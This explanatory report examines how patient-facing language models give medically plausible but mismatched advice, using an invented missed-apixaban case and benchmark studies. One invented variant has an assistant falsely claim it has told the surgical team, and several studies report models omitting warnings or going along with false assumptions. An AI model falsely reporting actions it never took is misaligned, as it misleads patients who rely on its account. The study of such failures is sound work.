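# Rare but clinically important errors in language models' advice to patients

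## Three ways health advice can fail a patient

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to answer questions in ordinary words. Patient-facing models answer patients, or relatives looking after them, on symptoms, medicines, test results, appointments and similar matters. Most of what they write is medically reasonable, but some answers lead a patient to do something unsafe. Such an answer may contain no false statements, because advice that is sound for most people can be wrong for the person who asked. A mismatch is a point where a model's answer does not fit what a particular patient, in a particular service, needs or can do, even if the answer is medically plausible.

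### Where patients meet these models

Patients get advice from language models in three settings, of which the general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is by far the largest. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, according to an OpenAI figure reported in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026). A general chatbot usually starts with only what the user types, but eligible US users can now connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI announced this feature in July in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

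Some health services run their own assistant, which can access the patient's record and direct patients to the service's appointments. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched PatientGPT, built by K Health, in April 2026. Sutter Health and Reid Health have been piloting Emmie, from the medical-records company Epic. PatientGPT answers general questions freely. When patients describe their own symptoms, it switches to an intake mode that uses fixed clinical flowcharts and then directs them to an emergency room, urgent care, a telehealth visit or their usual doctor. Hartford expects to have invited more than a million adults to use it by the end of 2026, according to HealthTech (2026).

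The remaining setting is the draft reply, which a model writes for a clinician to edit and approve before it goes to the patient. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, an Epic tool called Art drafts plain-language notes on laboratory and imaging results while the clinician reviews those results. More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

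For safety, the important difference is whether a clinician reads the answer before the patient does. Use is unsupervised when no clinician does, and this includes use of the hospital's own assistant as well as general chatbots. At Hartford, clinicians monitored every conversation during the pilot, and the plan at launch was for them to read a random 20 or so a day while a separate AI agent reviewed them all. Not every patient acts on a chatbot's answer, but a clinician who reads the conversation afterwards cannot take back advice the patient has already followed. Draft replies are supervised, but this helps only as far as the clinician reads them carefully. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) warns of low-quality passages going out to patients unedited.

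### The three errors

Policy nonalignment is advice that conflicts with the rules of the body responsible for the care, whether a clinic, an insurer, a national programme or the law. (AI companies have usage policies too, about what their models may be used for. Those are a different matter.)

An incomplete answer omits something the patient needs to act safely, such as a warning sign, a contraindication (a reason this person should not have a given treatment), a response to part of what the patient asked, or a question the model should have asked back. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested how 11 models sort patients by urgency. The most common error was failing to recognise that the patient had not yet given enough information, and many of the models immediately gave advice based on a vague description.

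An infeasible action is a suggested step that the patient cannot take, such as phoning a clinic that is closed. The term also covers a step that the system says it has taken or will take but doesn't, as when it confirms an appointment that nobody has booked.

### A missed tablet on a Friday evening

The following case is invented, but the drug rules in it are real. A woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, at 8 am and 8 pm every day because an irregular heart rhythm raises her risk of a stroke. At 9 pm on a Friday, she finds the evening tablet still in its box. She is due to have a procedure at 10 am on Monday under spinal anaesthetic, which is injected into the lower back. She tells a language model that she has missed tonight's blood thinner and that her procedure is on Monday, and asks what she should do.

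Her clinic, in England, follows the UK Clinical Pharmacy Association's guidance *Apixaban*, which sets the number of doses a patient omits according to the bleeding risk. Patients omit one dose before a low-risk endoscopy, three before other procedures of low or moderate risk, and five before high-risk procedures or a spinal anaesthetic. For a procedure on Monday morning, they take the last tablet on Sunday, Saturday or Friday evening respectively. This patient's last tablet is the one in the box.

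The drug's US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, has boxed warnings about both stopping and continuing the drug. Stopping early raises the risk of clots, and a patient who has a spinal injection while on the drug can bleed around the spinal cord, which can cause permanent paralysis.

Suppose first that she asks the hospital's own assistant, which has her record and the clinic's letter, and that it produces this:

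> You are only an hour late, so take tonight's tablet now, with some food. Take one, not two. It is your last before the procedure. Your clinic wants you to miss five doses, so take none on Saturday, Sunday or Monday morning. The team will tell you when to start again. If your face droops, an arm goes weak or your speech slurs, call 999 at once. If you are unsure about anything tonight, NHS 111 is open.

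This advice is fluent and mostly correct. Taking the tablet with food is unnecessary, since apixaban works with or without it, but harmless. She takes the tablet, stops, and arrives on Monday 61 hours after her last dose. The association's guidance equates five missed doses with a gap of 60 to 67 hours.

In another version of this case, the assistant tells her to stop the tablets 48 hours before the procedure instead of telling her to omit five doses. This is policy nonalignment, although the advice matches the US label, which recommends stopping at least 48 hours before procedures with a moderate or high risk of bleeding. She counts back to 10 am on Saturday and takes that day's 8 am tablet because she thinks it is allowed. This leaves a gap of 50 hours before Monday's procedure, which satisfies the US label but breaks her clinic's rule. The anaesthetist may postpone the procedure or, if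 nobody asks about the tablets, go ahead with more of the drug in her blood than the clinic meant to allow. The better interval is open to debate, and the label itself states that the optimal timing for spinal procedures is unknown, but a patient at home on a Friday night can't settle the question, and her clinic is responsible for the result. UK guidance advises clinicians to tell patients how many doses to omit, because instructions in hours or days cause confusion about when to stop.

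An incomplete answer would keep the original five doses but leave out the sentence about the drooping face. Clinicians call such a sentence safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes should prompt them to seek care, how soon and where. The patient follows the schedule exactly, and most likely nothing happens. But if her speech slurs for ten minutes on Sunday afternoon, she may not connect it with the tablets she is not taking, and may wait until morning to tell the nurse. The omission does no harm unless the symptom appears, so someone reading the answer can easily overlook it.

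In the infeasible version, the reply begins, "I have let the surgical team know. Wait for their call before you take anything." The model has not contacted anyone. She waits up for the call, then goes to bed without taking the tablet. Her last dose was therefore at 8 am on Friday, 74 hours before the procedure. Taking the tablet at nine would have shortened that gap by 13 hours. Telling her to ring the clinic first would have had much the same effect, since the clinic had closed at five.

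Which of these errors is likely depends on the setting. A general chatbot without her records would have to ask what her clinic had told her about Monday and which blood thinner she takes, because the NHS gives separate missed-dose rules for warfarin and for newer drugs such as apixaban. A draft reply might be correct in every detail but sit in an inbox until Monday, too late to help her decide whether to take the weekend's tablets.

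### Where the errors overlap

Suppose the general chatbot doesn't ask about the procedure and repeats the standard advice. The NHS's *How and when to take apixaban* advises taking a forgotten dose on remembering it, taking the next at the usual time and then continuing as normal. This is right for someone with no procedure ahead, but for her it is incomplete, because it omits the clinic's stopping rule, and nonaligned, because continuing as normal breaks that rule. She takes four more tablets by Sunday night and arrives 14 hours after the last one. If the model had also told her to check with her clinic before Saturday's dose, the answer would still lack the stopping rule, and it would also contain an infeasible action, because she could not carry out that check.

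A single sentence can therefore receive two or three labels, so the rates for the three errors cannot simply be added together. Anyone counting the errors has to decide beforehand whether an answer can have more than one label.

This is a working division that no professional body has adopted as a standard, but the idea behind it predates language models. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010), in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, studied doctors who overlooked a patient's circumstances, such as money, access to care or support at home. The health-improvement organisation IHI also uses the term "contextual error" for a decision that follows the guideline but is inappropriate for the patient. Li, Kohane and Zitnik (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, apply the term to medical AI outputs that look plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the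 situation.

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) sorts the failures of models helping patients through care tasks, such as dressing a wound, into five kinds. One of them, leaving the patient's actual question unanswered, amounts to an incomplete answer. Another does not clearly fit any of the three errors described here. In an example of it, a patient asked a voice-only assistant whether the packet in her hand was the Vaseline, and the model, which could not see the packet, agreed that it appeared to be. The same study found that more medical and procedural context reduced errors in all seven models tested but did not eliminate them in any, which is a reason not to expect too much from linking a model to the patient's record.

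### Why these are not fabricated facts

Much of the public worry about language models concerns hallucination, in which a model states something false or without basis. If the assistant had told the woman to take two tablets to make up for the one she missed, any pharmacist could have spotted the error without knowing who she was. But the pharmacist would need the clinic's letter to find the fault in "stop 48 hours before", and only someone who knows whether a message went out could find the fault in "wait for their call".

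Sometimes the correct answer depends on which health service is treating the patient. If she had found the tablet at 1 am, five hours late, NHS North East London's *Apixaban counselling checklist* (2023) would have had her take it immediately, because its limit is six hours. West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust's leaflet *Apixaban* sets the cut-off at midnight, so 1 am would have been too late. Neither rule is wrong, so a model that has learned both still needs information about which service is treating her.

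When researchers count omissions and fabrications separately, they can find more omissions. Liu's *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* cites a 2025 evaluation of model-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of outputs and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. Summarising a record is a much more constrained task than answering a worried patient, so the figures may not apply to conversation.

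The boundary between hallucination and mismatch is not always clear in practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of a tool that advises clinicians in Kenya, recorded hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses. In one, the model flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, at about 1,800 metres, where lower readings are expected. The reviewers classed this as hallucination, but it could equally be called a mismatch, since the model applied a general threshold in a place where it does not hold. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the general point in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that accuracy across a population does not establish that a claim applies to a particular person in a particular setting.

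### Rare per what?

People who describe these errors as rare seldom say what they are counting. Take 100 patients who each have four conversations of five answers, 2,000 answers in all, and suppose that ten of the answers are dangerous. That is one answer in 200. If each falls to a different patient, it is also one conversation in 40 and one patient in ten. If all ten fall to the same patient, it is one patient in 100, and the rate per answer has not moved. (What a low rate means for a service with millions of users is a further question.)

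Answers in a conversation also depend on each other. *CARE-Bench* points out that reassuring patients too early may stop them from disclosing more, so a model can make a mistake in its second answer and then respond sensibly to an incomplete story. A reviewer who scores each answer separately would find at most one error.

Hartford's testers, who were deliberately trying to make PatientGPT fail, recorded a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios. A pilot of 400 real conversations in March 2026 then revealed no apparent safety issues, according to K Health's founder. These published results don't contradict each other, because the testers chose scenarios that were dangerous, while the pilot covered whatever patients happened to ask. Adam Rodman, an internist who studies clinical reasoning, told Palmer that the 8.5% is hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios the testers used,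 and Hartford's study did not specify them. Converting the figure into a rate per conversation would also require knowing how often real patients have problems of that kind.

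## Why a low error rate does not settle the question of safety

Even if Hartford could state a precise, low rate of dangerous answers from PatientGPT, judging patients' safety would still require knowing how often they ask, what they do with the answers, whether anyone checks the answers before patients see them, and how many answers the testers read to calculate the rate. The round numbers in this section are illustrative, and measured figures are given with their source.

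### What an average leaves out

Two models can have the same average score even if only one of them gives dangerous advice. Suppose graders score 100 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The first model earns 99 fives and a single 1, for telling a patient with stroke symptoms to rest until morning. The second earns 96 fives and four fours, and the flaws in those four answers are harmless. Both models average 4.96.

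Models with nearly equal overall scores can differ widely in how often their answers are unsafe. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8, well within the margin of error. Yet 27.0% of Sonnet's answers failed a harm criterion, for either unsafe advice or an unsafe omission, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored replies to real patients' questions against physicians' answers. GPT-5 averaged 65.0 and the older GPT-4o averaged 53.4, but they were wrong almost equally often, in 11.3% and 11.7% of replies. GPT-5's average was higher mainly because it gave more fully correct answers and fewer partly correct ones.

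A change that makes models more accurate can also make dangerous errors more common. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to harm. When the researchers replaced a simple lookup of reference articles with a multi-step search, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but the rate of high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%.

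One remedy is to score safety checks as all or nothing, so that the good points in an answer can't offset a dangerous one. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*, where an answer that missed a critical point got zero on that check however good the rest was. Averaging across answers can still hide that zero.

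### One patient, many answers

If each answer independently has a probability p of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 0.5% per answer, a patient who reads 20 answers has about a 9.5% chance of reading at least one serious error, and a patient who reads 100 has about a 39% chance.

Half a per cent is a reasonable error rate to assume for a good model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5, in its slower "thinking" mode, made errors in 0.4% of high-stakes situations on the company's own health test, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o.

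The formula requires errors to be independent, and they aren't, because some questions and some patients are harder than others. Suppose that a model never makes a serious error for 95 patients in 100, but each answer has a 10% chance of containing one for the other five, who take blood thinners and have a procedure coming up. The overall rate is still 0.5%. Over 20 answers, each of those five has an 88% chance of receiving at least one serious error. About 4.4% of all patients would therefore receive one, less than half the share expected if errors were independent.

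If the average error rate stays the same, clustering errors among some patients always lowers the share of patients affected, because raising the risk for someone who will probably meet an error anyway adds little to the count. The share would be only 10% even if no patient got two errors, so 9.5% is close to the worst case for the population, but it greatly understates the risk for patients in the difficult group.

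Measured errors do cluster. When Wind and colleagues' 34 models answered without reference material, between 18 and 33 of them gave a high-risk wrong answer to each of the 15 most dangerous questions. Eight of the models answered each question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and taking the majority answer lowered their high-risk error rate only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Multiple-choice radiology differs greatly from advice to patients, but if the pattern carries over, a patient who checks a worrying answer by asking again learns very little. Evidence from real use also suggests clustering. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by users in four countries. They found about one health conversation in five to be high-risk, but only 52–62% of users were affected. If high-risk conversations occurred independently and all users had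 equally many health conversations, nearly all users would have been affected.

The true figure could also exceed 9.5%. Testers often measure the error rate on single questions that contain all the relevant facts, and performance drops when the model has to ask for those facts. In Ma and colleagues' dental cases, GPT-5.2 scored 0.71 out of 1 when it received the full case and 0.49 when it had to question a simulated patient. If serious errors also become more common when the model has to ask for facts, the 0.5% rate is too low, and so is every figure calculated from it.

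### Many patients, unequal harms

A service's total expected harm is the number of answers × the error rate × the chance that the patient acts on the error × the severity of the result. The table applies this formula to a million answers and two hypothetical errors, with severity measured in days of healthy life lost.

| | Needless advice to take a tablet with food | Telling a patient with stroke symptoms to wait until morning |
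|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Wrong answers | 50,000 | 50 |
| Chance the patient acts | 60% | 40% |
| Days lost per patient who acts | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Total days lost | 300 | 20,000 |

The stroke error is a thousand times rarer than the food error but does about 67 times as much harm in total. This result depends heavily on the figure of 1,000 days, and a different assessor might choose another number, but even at 100 days the stroke error would still do more harm. A team that worked only on its overall error rate would spend its time on the advice about food, because errors there are more common.

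*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues against letting models sort patients by urgency on their own, mainly because of this difference in how serious the errors are. In its example, a 41-year-old woman reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and the model doesn't ask. It suggests tension headache or migraine and assigns her to routine follow-up. The paper judges missing such a bleed to be orders of magnitude worse than doing an unnecessary scan.

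The number of people using a model does not affect an individual patient's risk, but it does affect how much harm the model's provider should expect. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports billions of health messages a week. Even at one billion, an error in one message per million would mean a thousand errors a week. A widely used model's blind spots also affect everyone who asks, whereas a doctor's affect only that doctor's patients. In OpenAI's monitoring, the share of health responses flagged for a factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That is a large improvement, but an answer with no factual problem can still be wrong for a particular patient.

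### What a reviewer catches

If a model's error rate is p and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors before patients see the answers, the rate that reaches patients is p(1 − c). A reviewer who catches 90% of errors reduces an error rate of 0.5% to 0.05%, or one answer in 2,000. In unsupervised use, c is the share of errors that patients can catch themselves.

Clinicians don't catch every harmful recommendation. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of a decision-support tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation and clinicians adopted it, fully or partly, in 59% of those cases. If partial adoption counts as a miss, clinicians caught the harmful recommendation in 41% of those cases, and they adopted some harmful advice in about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

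A single value of c is also too simple, because some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious, such as a double dose, and patients catch 95% of them. The other half are visible only to someone holding the clinic's letter, and patients catch 10%. If the model's error rate is 0.5%, the rate of errors that patients miss is about 0.24%, and nearly all of those are the second kind. If the developer then eliminates every obvious error, the model's error rate halves, but the rate of missed errors only falls from 0.24% to 0.23%. Mismatches can therefore matter more than their share of all errors suggests, because patients often have no way to spot them.

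### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers read N answers and find no serious errors. If the true rate of such errors is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since at any higher rate, testers would find none less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/N.

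This is the rule of three, a standard tool in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general expression for other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

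By this rule, 110 answers with no high-severity errors are still compatible with a true rate of about 2.7%, or one answer in 37. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no high-severity answer among 110 on vascular disease and surgery, but says that this allows no conclusion about safety. The answers came from only 22 questions put to five chatbots. Hartford's pilot of 400 conversations found no apparent safety issues, but the true rate could still be 0.75%, which would mean 750 dangerous conversations a month in a service that handles 100,000.

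Ruling out a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes about 3,000 answers with no serious errors, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If a clinician needs five minutes to read each answer properly, the smaller test takes 250 hours and the larger takes 2,500. One serious error in 3,000 answers raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, and testers would have to review roughly 4,750 answers in total, without finding another, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

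Even these numbers are optimistic. When a study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. Graders can easily overlook omissions, and if they notice only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to 6/N. The rule also requires independent answers from the population that matters. Three thousand answers with no errors found, all to tidy questions about common conditions, reveal little about how the model would advise a patient with two conditions and an upcoming procedure.

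### Scoring the worst answer

OpenAI addressed part of this problem in 2025 with HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations that it developed with 262 physicians. The physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the answers. HealthBench introduced a measure called worst-at-k to supplement the average score. The model answers each question k times, and the testers keep the lowest score for each question and average these scores across the questions. If four attempts at one question score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the average for that question is 0.7 and the worst-at-4 is 0.2. Many patients ask the same question, and worst-at-k estimates how good an answer the unluckiest of k patients would get.

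Early results were poor. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) puts the drop from average to worst case on HealthBench at about a third. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), which used 60 cases and ten answers to each, scores at k = 10 fell by about a third for the steadiest model, MedGPT, and by two thirds for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Ma and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2025 on 74 dental cases, with newer models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model's score still fell as k rose, least on multiple-choice questions and most in conversations with a simulated patient. (Some of the authors work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, one of the top performers.)

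Worst-at-k can also mislead, because it penalizes occasional failures on many questions more than constant failures on a few. Suppose two models both give acceptable answers 99.5% of the time. One has a 0.5% chance of failing on any question, so its worst-at-10 is 0.995^10, or 95.1%. The other fails every time on one question in 200 and never on the rest, so its worst-at-10 is still 99.5%. The second model scores higher, but every patient who asks a question it fails on will get an unacceptable answer, such as one that omits the clinic's stopping rule. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models in general, describes the almost identical "worst-of-k" as a measure of repeatability and cautions against treating it as a measure of robustness to unfamiliar questions.

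Published averages are higher for current models, but they reveal little about the worst answers. The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, up from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of questions from clinicians, up from 60.5. Both scores are adjusted for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is nearing a noise ceiling, beyond which differences between the best models mean little. The section reports only average scores, not worst-at-k. Another part of the system card does include results for repeated attempts. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading, they succeeded at least once in 15 tries in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could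 also report results over repeated attempts for health answers.

### Compared with what?

All of these calculations compare a model with an ideal in which nobody gets bad advice, but patients don't have that option. Without the model, they would use a search engine, wait three days for a hurried appointment, ask a relative or do nothing, and each of these has an error rate too. If these alternatives mislead patients 2% of the time, a model that misleads them 0.5% of the time prevents three errors for every one it makes, and withholding it until it is perfect would do harm.

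The most direct evidence for this view comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. It asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 responses in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs, failed to ask for context and ignored local healthcare arrangements less often than the physicians did. Those faults are close to the mismatches this report is about, so the result reflects more than style.

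However, it does not show what happens to patients. The physicians were answering messages from strangers, whereas a patient's own clinic has the patient's record, knows its own rules and can call back. Patients also have to use the answer. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public in which people who had a language model's help did no better than people who didn't. Yet when tested alone, the models, which have since been superseded, identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

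The comparison also depends on what each patient would have done without the model. Suppose that 80% of a model's users would otherwise have searched the web or guessed, with an error rate of 2%, and the other 20% would have phoned a nurse, with an error rate of 0.1%. Their combined error rate without the model is about 1.6%, so a model with a rate of 0.5% is a clear improvement on average. But for those who would have phoned the nurse, the model's error rate is five times higher. A provider could keep most of the benefit by making the nurse easier to reach, but would see no reason to do so if it looked only at the average.

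Too much caution can also cause harm. If missing a dangerous headache is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, minimising expected harm means sending in anyone whose chance of a dangerous cause is above about 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, nearly a thousand people go unnecessarily for each one who needed to. They lose a night, crowd the emergency department and may ignore the next warning. Refusing to answer isn't safe either. If an assistant had refused to discuss blood thinners with the woman who missed her apixaban tablet, she might have skipped it and gone 13 hours longer without the drug.

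A fair test of safety compares harm with the model to harm without it, but the comparison requires figures that arithmetic can't supply. Few people have measured how often a search engine or a rushed phone call misleads patients, and nobody can measure such a rate for patients who would have sought no advice. Arithmetic also can't settle how to weigh a stroke against a thousand wasted evenings, or whether a service may prevent fifty injuries among patients who would have asked nobody if it causes five extra injuries among patients who would have phoned the clinic.

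## What experts find when they grade single answers

Most published error rates for health advice come from one kind of study. Researchers put a fixed set of questions to several models, hide which model wrote which answer, and ask clinicians to grade the answers on a scale. These studies are inexpensive and need no patients, but their results depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose, whether the model is allowed to ask follow-up questions, and whether graders use a list of required points or their own judgement.

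Graders use their own categories, which do not exactly match the three errors. Incomplete answers appear under several names, including missing information, omission and missing history-taking (failing to ask about the patient's circumstances). Policy nonalignment and infeasible actions rarely appear, because a question typed into an empty chat window involves no clinic rules that the answer could break and no booking system that could fail to make an appointment.

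### Short questions and missing facts

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and pediatrics. In late 2024 the team entered each question, with nothing added, on the chatbots' public websites. Fifteen licensed physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated an answer acceptable if it matched what a board-certified specialist would write in reply. They rated anything worse as problematic and recorded what was wrong with it.

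The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Meta's Llama. Physicians judged an answer unsafe if it could harm a patient who acted on it, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. The average grades of these two models were much closer, at 4.02 for Claude and 3.75 for GPT-4o on a five-point scale. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages describe late 2024 and are a poor guide to what a patient would get today.

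The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history, even though physicians recorded this only when it made the answer itself problematic. The researchers explain that the label would otherwise have applied to practically every answer. Depending on the chatbot, 18–22% of answers left out a critical fact or piece of advice. Gemini's reply about what to do after a miscarriage covered physical care, grief and future pregnancies, but not the symptoms that should send a woman to the emergency department. Llama's reply to a parent with a suicidal child suggested asking the child directly about a plan, but didn't advise going to hospital if there was one.

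The chatbots differed much more in what they got wrong than in what they left out. Llama's answers contained false, outdated or otherwise faulty content more than three times as often as Claude's. The differences in how often they left out information or failed to ask about the patient's history were not statistically significant. The 222 answers per chatbot may have been too few to detect a modest difference, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model can become more accurate without becoming much more complete.

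### How the choice of questions moves the rate

About a year and a half later, Zhong and colleagues got almost the opposite result with newer chatbots, including ones labelled ChatGPT-5.5-thinking and Gemini-3.5-flash. Vascular surgeons gave 107 of the 110 answers the top mark for agreement with guidelines.

The models had surely improved, but the questions were also easier to answer completely. Draelos and colleagues had left out questions that ask for knowledge because they considered requests for advice more dangerous. The vascular set includes knowledge questions such as "What is carotid artery stenosis?" and several that ask outright for warning signs, such as which sudden leg symptoms need emergency care. A model is unlikely to omit warning signs when the question asks for them, but the patients most at risk from an omission are those who don't know to ask.

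The 2024 results show how much the choice of questions alone can change the rate of problematic answers. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the 222 questions, so all 275 problematic answers came from the other 142. The rate was 48% on those 142, compared with 31% overall. All four chatbots gave problematic answers to nine questions, including how to treat hypothermia and what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. If the chatbots had failed independently of each other, about two such questions would be expected. Some of this clustering may come from the grading, however, since the same physician graded all four answers to a question, and a strict physician would tend to fail them together.

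The vascular study's guideline score also had a ceiling effect, meaning that too many answers earned the top mark for the scale to separate excellent answers from barely adequate ones. The score ran only from 0 to 2, and ChatGPT and Grok both earned a 2 on all 22 questions. Yet on DISCERN, an established measure of the quality of health information that runs from 16 to 80, ChatGPT's answers averaged 47.6 and Grok's 58.7. DISCERN doesn't measure safety, but the gap shows that answers of different quality could earn the same top mark.

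When nearly every answer gets top marks, agreement between graders also looks better than it is, because they will agree most of the time whatever they think of the few weak answers. Before a senior colleague settled the final scores, the two surgeons gave the same guideline mark to 108 of the 110 answers (98.2%). But weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its confidence interval ran from about 0 to 1. These figures are consistent with each surgeon marking down two answers, only one of which was the same. That would also account for the three answers with lower marks in the final scores.

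All three answers lacked caveats that the patient would need. One was Gemini's reply about managing blood thinners before vascular surgery, which included too little on how the timing depends on the drug, the patient's kidneys and the risk of bleeding. All five chatbots earned the top mark on a related question, whether someone on blood thinners can have a spinal anaesthetic. Those answers may well deserve that mark as general information, but the woman who missed her apixaban tablet could have read any of them and still not known that her clinic wanted her to omit five doses.

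### Omissions counted against errors

Draelos and colleagues' physicians labelled whole answers, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded individual points in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They used the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, to build 941 tasks covering six stages of care, from first tests to follow-up after treatment. Each task had a rubric specific to that patient, with 17,688 criteria across all the rubrics. Cancer specialists led the writing and reviewed the results. For criteria on decisions, use of evidence and assessment of the patient's current state, a failure counted as an error if the answer contradicted the criterion and as an omission if the answer never addressed it.

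Omissions were more common than errors in 29 of the 30 models. GPT-5.1, which omitted the least, missed 5.2% of criteria and got 3.7% wrong. Gemini 3.1 missed 11.7% and got 4.1% wrong. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose two rates were almost equal.

The balance shifted sharply with the task:

| Stage of care | Decisions omitted | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the first tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
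| Working out how far the cancer has spread | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Choosing treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Follow-up after treatment | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Staging means assigning a tumour to a category according to its spread, so a model nearly always gives an answer, which may be wrong. Planning tests is more open-ended, and models often correctly proposed the biopsy and scans but left out screening for hepatitis B or a baseline hearing test. Most advice to patients is also open-ended, which is a reason to expect omissions there too, although the tasks graded here were clinicians' requests with the patient's records attached.

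The totals also depend on the rubric. Graders will find more omissions with a list of 20 points that an answer ought to mention than with a list of five, so omissions outnumber errors partly because of how the specialists wrote their criteria. The rubric less easily explains the difference between stages. A language model graded the answers and agreed with clinicians 80% of the time in a sample, while the clinicians agreed with each other 84% of the time.

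### When answering the question is the mistake

A 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. It is now red, and she asks how best to remove what she thinks is a splinter. A doctor would tell her to have the toe examined at once instead of explaining how to remove the splinter, because infections in diabetic feet can spread quickly. Clinicians call this redirection, which means correcting the assumption behind a question and responding to the patient's actual situation.

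The example is from *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,103 exchanges from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs in which a verified clinician had redirected the patient. The researchers altered the published examples to protect privacy. They gave 100 of the questions to five models. GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers and supplied what the patient had asked for in 73%, so at least 61 of the 100 answers did both. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected an assumption in 78% and went along with one in 60%. The other three models, which anyone can download, did worse on both measures.

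The test is strict in that any instructions for removing the splinter count against the model, even if the same answer tells the woman to go to an emergency department. Some patients who read both the instructions and the warning would surely go. But the warning can be a very small part of the answer. Physicians looked closely at ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, and in three the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

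These answers include the warning about infection, but they are mismatches because they also give this patient instructions for a procedure she should not attempt. A grader who checked only for the warning would have passed most of them.

Better recognition of false assumptions would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of the false assumptions in each question, it corrected at least one every time but still went along with the question in 60% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 went along with 33% of questions when given the list, down from 60% without it. Sambara and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train models to answer what the user asked, but they did not test this. All their questions needed redirecting, so the study could not measure how often a model would wrongly redirect a sensible question. A language model graded these answers too, and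 it agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample.

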